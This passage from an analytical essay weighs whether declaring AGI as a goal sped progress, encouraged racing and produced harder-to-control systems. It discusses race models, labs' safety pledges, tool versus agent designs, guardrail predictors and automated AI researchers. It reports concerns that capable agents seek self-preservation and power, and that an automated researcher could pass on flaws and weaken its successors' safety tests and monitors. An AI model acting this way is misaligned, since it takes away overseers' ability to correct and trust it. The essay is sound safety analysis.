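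Without the goal, a delay of a few years seems more likely than no delay or a delay of decades. This estimate is based on how rivals behaved after OpenAI had shown them what was possible, so the delay could have been longer. The goal also didn't reliably lead laboratories to language models. DeepMind had the goal from the start, and Google's money, but became famous for teaching machines to play games. OpenAI also spent years on a system to play the video game Dota 2.

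### The projects nobody discusses

A history that focuses on OpenAI and DeepMind makes stating the goal look more effective than it was. Only a handful of the 72 AGI projects counted in 2020 have trained frontier models, and most of the others have had little visible effect.

Success by one or two projects is weak evidence that the goal improved anyone's chances. If each of 72 projects independently had a 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97^72, or about 89%. People would still hear mostly from the winner's founders, and its success would look like proof that ambition works.

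Money also complicates the comparison. Of the four large projects in the 2020 survey, two became frontier developers. The other two, the brain projects in Lausanne, have ended without producing a working emulation of a human brain. Projects with rich founders and investors can pursue a grand goal and also buy a great deal of computing, so it is hard to tell whether the goal or the computing explains their success. A fair test would compare laboratories that had equal budgets and differed only in their goal, and even Google Brain and DeepMind fit that description only roughly.

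The second premise could still be true despite the number of failures. A goal can make the field as a whole more likely to reach human-level AI even if most people who adopt the goal fail. The goal can attract many attempts, or persuade one well-funded group to try something that everyone else considers too expensive.

### Sceptics of the present route

If large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, all this spending may have sped up the wrong technology. Yann LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that enlarging models that predict text would not be enough. He wanted machines to learn an abstract model of how the world works, partly by watching it, and to use that model to plan. His view was common. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence,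 published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The results of 2026 have made part of this scepticism hard to defend, namely the claim that systems built on language models can only repeat variations on their training data. Within six months, the best models went from near zero to well over 50% on ARC-AGI-3, and models have also solved open problems in mathematics.

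These results have less bearing on LeCun's more specific doubts about understanding the physical world, because neither a small grid-based game nor a proof tests that very well. Sceptics can also rightly say that larger text predictors alone did not produce the results, since the newest systems owe much to reinforcement learning and elaborate harnesses. But the results still count against the prediction that the whole approach would stall.

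François Chollet argued more directly against the goal's usefulness in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had ended open publication of frontier research and drawn nearly everyone into working on language models. He gave no calculation for the figure, which looks too high given the later gains on his own benchmark.

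His complaint about secrecy is more persuasive. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI was free to build on it. In 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training method out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. By withholding such details, the companies pursuing AGI may have made the next important step harder to find for researchers working on translation or protein folding.

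## Whether the goal starts a race and lowers caution

A race can start even if every company in an industry thinks a slower pace would be safer, because slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. The model helps show what declaring a goal would have to change to make companies less careful.

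### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its system then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

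A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected value from winning is therefore just under s − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

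s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it already expects from the leader's success. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, Δ/e with a maximum of 1, and the same reason for it.

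They then let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. When it is close to zero, almost any team could win by taking enough risk, and no team takes any precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
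|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

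Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to take risks. But knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and e = 0.5, for example, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

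### Where a declared goal enters the model

A company's declared goal does not appear in these formulas, so it can matter only by changing a quantity that does, most likely e. In an ordinary market, the company with the second-best product can still be profitable. If executives believe that the first company to build AGI will dominate everything afterwards, coming second looks much worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues, mainly about states, that if every party puts enormous value on arriving first, there will probably be less time for alignment and less money for safety research.

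A higher e reduces safety only above a threshold. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain complete safety until e rises above 0.3. Beyond that, doubling e halves the leader's safety.

A declared goal could also lower e if it came with a promise to share the rewards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to such a pledge, in which companies would share exceptionally large profits. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and a μ of 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's average payoff from 0.17 to 0.44. Some of that increase comes from the smaller penalty for losing, and the rest comes from fewer disasters.

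Under a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). The clause, which appeared to end on 27 April 2026, gave OpenAI a financial reason to build a system that counted as AGI, beyond the profit from the system itself. But it is weak evidence about racing, because it rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI whether or not it was first.

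There is better evidence that the goal drew in more teams. Twice, people who were worried about one company's pursuit of AGI responded by creating another competitor. In May 2015, when DeepMind already belonged to Google, Altman emailed Elon Musk that nobody was likely to stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they wanted a safety-first company and believed that leading on safety required building advanced models.

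When e and μ are both 1 and every team's capability is known, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. This calculation assumes the new team is like the others, but the founders of both companies hoped to be more careful than the companies they were worried about. In this model, a more careful team makes the world safer only if it wins or if its lead is so large that the others give up.

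Rivals learn from a declaration what a company wants, but very little about how close it is. They learn much more from benchmark scores and product launches, which companies would make public anyway to attract customers. These seem to show that the leaders are close together. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Nobody can convert months into Δ, but a short lead in time probably means a small Δ, and so little room for caution.

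### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a single finish line, in which each team chooses its safety level once. Several economists have since changed those assumptions and reached some different conclusions.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model a race with a finish line, but their companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the earlier model, more companies means more danger, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. They also find that with enough companies, all of them keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

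This could explain why executives warn about a technology while spending billions on it. But the model assumes that companies see enormous value in being the first to achieve AGI, so it can show the effects of that belief but not whether declaring the goal creates it.

Companies may also have reasons to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release AI systems rather than how fast they develop them. When releasing first brings an advantage, companies release too early, particularly if their technologies are similar. But a company can also let its rivals release first and learn from the results, which can delay releases for longer than would be best for the companies jointly.

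*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two companies continually choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A company's profits grow as its own capability improves and shrink as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

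Whether the two companies race depends on four quantities. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety advances at rate g, on a scale where full-speed development is 1. The risk from racing ahead of safety is λ, roughly the rate at which disasters would occur. In an equilibrium, neither company could do better by changing course alone.

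| Risk from racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not a permanently safe joint pace |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or a safe joint pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | A safe joint pace, but not permanent racing |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is set at 0.9. Two companies that are level with each other and with safety would then both earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. But if one company is slightly ahead and its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately. This small difference is enough to keep both companies racing.

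Greater danger makes racing less likely here, because a disaster would end the companies' own profits. The usual fear is the opposite, that the most dangerous technology will produce the most reckless competition. A declared goal could therefore help, because a company that knows it is trying to build something as capable as a person may take the risk of disaster more seriously than one that thinks it is improving a search engine. If its rivals do too, they may be able to hold one another to a safe pace. But the companies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe also understand the danger and race anyway, so recognising it does not guarantee restraint.

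Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They consider companies that can hide new capabilities until release. When the risk is in the middle range and the delay before release is long enough, the companies cannot sustain a safe joint pace, because one could build a large lead before its rival noticed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams never respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Real companies make new decisions every few months, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness more convincing.

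### How large the prize has to be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts a rough estimate of the effects of competition. In its model, three laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for commercial leadership. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

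| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common pace, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while laboratories that keep to the common pace take 69. Even without a contest, the risk is higher than at the common pace because each laboratory considers only its own share of the harm its speed could cause. Gan calculates that the contest explains about 65% of the gap between racing and the common pace on average, and this neglect of harm to others explains the rest. The exact split depends on which cause is removed first.

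These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the actual risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research, and made the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%.

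In the calculation most relevant to a declared goal, Gan varies the size of the prize. In the baseline, the prize is half of what the laboratories stand to gain. When he reduces it to a quarter and keeps the strength of the contest the same, racing laboratories spend only 8% of their computing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When he increases it to three quarters, they race at the model's maximum speed. So if talk of AGI persuades laboratories that the winner will take nearly everything, it could make them race considerably harder, even if they would have raced somewhat without it. Nobody has measured how much such talk changes the prize executives expect.

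### People in an artificial race

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played competing companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of the two-player game. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The more often a company has chosen unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

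Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know only their own capability, where the weak teams take the risks. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier moves, so their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices.

However, an unsafe player in this game endangered only its own company. If AI developers lose control of their systems, outsiders suffer too, and players who risked their own winnings might be more or less careful with everyone's safety. The players also had a prize for getting ahead but no mission, so their behaviour is evidence about competition in general rather than about the goal of AGI.

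### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Some companies saw the danger of a race early. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development would become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

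In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI was promising to behave as if e were zero towards one kind of rival. If the rival believed this, it would no longer need to cut precautions to stay ahead of OpenAI. The promise follows directly from the stated goal, since a company that only wanted to sell a writing assistant would have had no reason to make it.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as part of a structure that gave OpenAI good incentives. The structure also capped shareholders' returns, which was meant to stop the company from risking a catastrophically dangerous release for the sake of unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

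There is no public record of OpenAI acting on its promise to step aside. That alone doesn't prove bad faith, because the conditions may never have been met. But OpenAI has wide discretion to decide whether they have been, since it judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely the rival is to succeed, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also applies only if the rival comes close before OpenAI does. OpenAI has already declared the AGI era based on its own model, so it could argue that this can no longer happen.

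The promise has also become less prominent. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out a new list for OpenAI. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) found that the list did not mention stepping aside for another project. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have stopped emphasising the promise without formally withdrawing it.

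### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

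That condition is close to the formula Δ/e, in which only a company that is well ahead can be careful without losing the race. If American laboratories are as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that its policy requires. It can still slow down voluntarily, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model, but the policy no longer commits it to slow down when the race is close.

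The rewritten policy is the clearest evidence here that competition can weaken a company's formal commitments. An executive could defend it by saying that a pause by one company achieves little if others continue. Gan's model partly supports this defence, because when one laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and think that rivals should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. But it is difficult to make the commitment convincing, because rivals are less likely to trust a company's promise to go slowly if the company drops it when the race gets close.

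Neither company's conduct shows what the companies were competing for. Anthropic could have rewritten its policy because it feared that someone else would build AGI first, that it would lose customers, or both.

### Whether profit would have been enough

The strongest objection to the third premise is that companies would race for profit even if none had declared human-level AI a goal. In Fudenberg and Koh, companies race for ordinary profits alone, and in Gan, the prize is commercial leadership. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also blames commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom.

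History gives the objection some support. DeepMind's and OpenAI's declarations did not start an industry-wide race. Google held back its own language model in 2021, then became much more urgent about releasing such systems after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. ChatGPT's popularity with customers seems to have alarmed Google far more than OpenAI's seven years of talk about AGI.

The goal could still have helped to start a race that companies now continue for profit. Without the goal, ChatGPT might have arrived later, and there would probably have been fewer independent companies ready to join the race.

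Ordinary competition can also encourage safety. Car buyers pay for good brakes, and a business will not keep using an AI system that deletes its files. But customers pay mainly for their own protection, so the price of a model reflects very little of the risk that it will escape its developer's control and harm people who never bought anything. A company seeking only profit would have this same problem in full.

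The third premise is therefore more convincing as an account of how the race began than as a guide to ending it. The goal attracted competitors and probably made winning look more valuable, but those competitors would remain if every company dropped the goal now. The premise would be stronger for a technology that nobody could sell yet, because the value of winning would then depend almost entirely on what people believed about the goal.

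### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic accepts that competition is dangerous but argues that a careful competitor can improve it. Amodei wants to start what he calls a race to the top, in which AI companies compete on safety, by showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

Amodei gives an example in his second essay on pacing, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted and criticised in December 2026. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

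Armstrong and colleagues' model has no room for this, because safety only ever slows a team down. It is easy to extend. Suppose that recruits and customers give every team back a fraction k of the speed that its precautions cost. The score becomes c − (1 − k)s, and the same reasoning as before allows the leader a safety level of

s = min(1, Δ/(e(1 − k)))

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, setting k to 0.5 would raise safety from 0.3 to 0.6, as much as halving e would. So the argument for a race to the top is sound if caution attracts enough talent and business. The argument doesn't depend on any team slowing down for the good of the others.

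Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Anthropic for entering two races at once. It is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top," and it encourages other companies to do both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how safe the top is, and he considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, so the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to advance the frontier. He can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, or that it would notice and stop if it couldn't.

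He thinks the recruiting effect is real and usually good, but that it could mislead. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits.

Both sides can cite a commitment from September. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls this excellent, and it is the kind of imitation among competitors that Amodei hopes for. But Mowshowitz also says that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect from rivals.

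A company can copy a practice like this without developing its models any more slowly, and most of the danger in Gan's model comes from speed. If every racing laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing on safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they all kept to a common pace, it would fall to about 6% even without the extra safety research. These numbers depend on Gan's scenario, but they suggest that for Anthropic's example to remove most of the danger, rivals would need to copy its restraint about speed as well as its safety practices. That restraint is the part of its policy that Anthropic has made conditional on being ahead.

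## Whether the goal leads to systems that are harder to control

A laboratory that develops AI slowly and carefully could still build a system that people struggle to control if its goal leads it to a dangerous design. The fourth premise is that human-level intelligence is such a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) come close to saying this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They write that researchers have used human thinking as a model for decades, and that anyone pursuing human-level performance naturally builds in agency (the ability to change the world to achieve goals) along with intelligence. They think a machine with intelligence alone could be very useful.

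### What matching a person requires

Suppose a company tells its engineers to build a machine that can do an office manager's job. The manager reads contracts, corrects spreadsheets and calms angry customers, so the machine needs broad abilities. The manager also sends emails without having each one approved and runs some projects for months, so the machine must be able to act without approval and keep working towards an aim for that long. The engineers have to provide all three properties, even if nobody discussed whether combining them was wise.

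In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts long-range planning as part of autonomy. He uses "full AGI" for systems that match or exceed top human experts in all three.

A system is fairly easy to control if it has only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or intelligence. A program that bids in online auctions acts by itself but can do little except bid, and Aguirre's Keep the Future Human ranks systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions can cover almost any subject, but a person still has to act on its answers. A machine with all three properties can act without waiting for anyone, may find methods its supervisors never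 considered, and can do the supervisors' jobs. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines with the same combination would let companies replace them wholesale.

Long tasks also make control harder because a system pursuing almost any aim over a long period will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money or computing power. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect capable agents to seek self-preservation and power as means to other ends. The original aim need not be malicious. The designers may have described it loosely, or the system may have learned a slightly different aim that produced the right behaviour throughout training and testing. A person who checks a long plan one step at a time may see nothing wrong, because each step can look ordinary.

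Bengio and colleagues also write that developers can make an agent safer by confining its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, or keeping it from planning far ahead. Each restriction removes something a machine would need to match a person, which is good evidence for the fourth premise. But this evidence applies only to definitions that require autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, and not to the ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

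### Many services instead of one agent

General ability could be spread across many systems instead of belonging to a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The collection can become general because some services develop new ones, building and testing them when a customer wants something that no existing service can do. Eventually the collection might do everything a superintelligent agent could do, without containing such an agent.

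Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A translation system, for example, will translate medical records better if it knows a lot about medicine. He adds that improving a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so AI research could also be divided into bounded tasks, with people guiding and monitoring it from outside without slowing it down much. On this view, agents are just one product that AI services can supply, and they offer no compelling advantage over the rest.

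The main objection to dividing work among services is that somebody has to split each job into parts and carry information between them, and a single system that remembers the whole job may make fewer mistakes. Since 2019 the industry has mostly trained a few general models and used them for everything, which is not what Drexler recommended. But companies often run those models on bounded tasks. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug to fix, fixes it and stops. Its limits come from the harness and the instructions, which a developer can loosen in an afternoon, whereas a system that had only learned to translate would be much harder to adapt for hacking.

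Drexler warns that services could empower criminals, make addictive products easier to build, and help someone develop a dangerous agent. He also says that the conditions under which a collection of services avoids behaving like an agent need further study. This is a large gap in his proposal, because its main advantage over a general agent depends on those conditions.

### Tools that become agents

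A simpler alternative is to build a machine that works out what to do and leaves people to do it. Karnofsky (2012) suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The institute wanted to ensure that the first AGI would have safe goals, and he thought it was neglecting the possibility of an AGI with no goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver can ignore that route, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

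Karnofsky described the difference as two short programs:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise P, given the data | Calculate which action would maximise P, given the data |
| 2 | Show a person the action, the reasons and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool's second step every time. Karnofsky also considered the objection that people racing for power would choose agents anyway. He replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so they would probably ignore theories about safe goals too. He thought the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

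In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons why this arrangement would not last. The first is economic. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and a better machine does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a system takes, speeding up the rest can't make the whole system more than 1/h times as fast. If a person causes half the delay in a trading system, for example, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern also cites chess, where human players used to add a great deal by choosing among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, players in such games increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking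 on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn and reason. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will usually learn more than one that can't. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this requires the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also considers only performance, and a buyer might sensibly prefer a slightly worse system that never does anything disastrous.

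Events since then have supported the economic argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude, the company's model, writes most of the company's code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. People still take part in the checking, but Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them less of it.

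Karnofsky was right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, since the same language model is a tool in a chat window and an agent when software carries out its instructions. But this also means that anyone can turn the tool into an agent by adding that software. Choosing an action may also involve some agency. Gwern points out that GPT-3 could imitate agents well after training only to predict text. A tool's advice can also affect the world without the tool acting, as when thousands of drivers follow the same suggested shortcut and block a small road.

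### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent agency from developing in the first place. Their proposal, Scientist AI, has one component that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It would learn to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies. LawZero, a non-profit working on the project, bases its design on the principle that an AI can understand the world without having preferences about how it turns out.

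A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when voters react to an election forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Affecting the real world would not make a forecast about that imagined world more accurate.

Scientist AI is intended to help human scientists, help people build more advanced AI safely, and serve as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail is the most relevant use if companies are going to build agents anyway. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if it exceeds a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) describes applying this to an agent that proposes installing a software patch.

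The limit has to be very strict for an agent that acts often. Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions a day and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^365,000, or about 31%. A guardrail would therefore need to tell apart probabilities much smaller than one in a million, even in unfamiliar situations where there are too few past cases to check its estimates.

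A more formal version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), appeared in June. Bengio led the team that wrote it, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper describes a predictor that learns from statements with added context, so that it can distinguish facts from people's claims. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use a prediction, so it does not reinforce making predictions come true.

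The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that lets through more than a set amount of harm. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among networks at the start of training, and that nothing in training directly encourages them. If the assumptions don't describe real training well, the proof gives much less reason to think the predictor is safe. The guarantee also covers only the predictor, and the paper acknowledges that people could use it as part of an agent. They could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve some aim, then carry out the most promising one, with or without a guardrail.

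If Scientist AI works at scale, it will show that very general intelligence does not require agency. The fourth premise would then be false for a laboratory whose goal was human-level understanding. It might still be true for a laboratory that wanted AI to do everything an employee does, because an employee acts as an agent and Scientist AI is designed not to.

### The Turing Trap

People can also lose control gradually, by giving machines work that they no longer know how to do or check. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes a similar risk in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He distinguishes automation, in which machines replace people at existing tasks, from augmentation, in which machines help people do things they could not do before. He argues that researchers who try to imitate human abilities favour automation, and that workers then lose bargaining power and with it their ability to insist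 on a share of the wealth and a say in decisions.

Brynjolfsson imagines that inventors in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time, such as herding sheep, making pots and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the later improvement in living standards came from doing new things, which a project to copy existing work would not have included.

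AI that replaces workers can be harder to control than AI that assists them. An accountant who uses an AI system sees its mistakes and can refuse to sign the accounts. If the company replaces her with the system, it loses that check. After a few years it may have nobody who can take the work back, so switching off a faulty system would also mean closing the department.

But Brynjolfsson thinks business leaders and policymakers, as well as researchers, have too much reason to favour automation. If one company makes a billion dollars with a thousand employees and another makes the same amount with none, the first company and its workers pay payroll and income taxes that the second avoids. Those incentives would remain even if every laboratory gave up the goal of human-level AI. Imitating a human skill can also help people, as a translation system does when a doctor and patient have no language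 in common. So the Turing Trap is a reason to worry about designing AI to imitate humans, but the stated goal accounts for only part of the trap.

### A machine that does AI research

The goal has recently become more specific. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Information, Pachocki gave that date in a 2025 livestream, along with a target of September 2026 for a system at the level of a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by the company's own measurements, it had met the intern target. The paper defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

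The aim of building an automated AI researcher affects control more directly than the aim of human-level AI does. An automated researcher would help design its successors, and it might also write their safety tests and the software that monitors them. If it were flawed, it could pass the flaw to the next model and also weaken the test that should have detected it. By contrast, a machine's ability to match people at law or accountancy would not by itself change how anyone builds the next machine, and if a legal assistant gives bad advice, another lawyer can catch the mistake.

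An automated AI researcher needs only some human abilities, so it could arrive before a machine that matches people at everything. If it did research much faster than people can read, its human supervisors would have to trust AI-written summaries.

Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less well understood. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody found or fixed. After ten generations, the chance that the latest model had no such flaw would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Better models might repair inherited flaws, however. Anthropic considers this possibility, and OpenAI gives it as one reason to pursue the project, since an automated researcher could also work on alignment. But people would still need to check the repairs, and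 human reviewers are already struggling to keep up.

Anthropic's own measurements show how far this kind of work has come:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times faster (May 2025) | About 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% of cases (April 2026) |

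A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the first test run four times faster. The last result is less impressive than it looks because Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged the suggestions.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

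People still mostly choose the problem. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intern is therefore quite close to Drexler's idea of automated research, in which systems do bounded tasks and people decide what to pursue.

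The automated researcher could remain close to that idea, since OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. But OpenAI also describes the work as progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), and admits that it does not yet know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely. It says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. OpenAI's description of this central project gives the fourth premise unusually strong support.

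Some of the talk about self-improving AI may be promotion. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company that cared only about profit would also want cheaper research, but its customers buy programming agents, and none of them needs an agent that can design its own successor. Building such an agent is therefore the choice that a stated goal is most likely to affect.

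### What customers want

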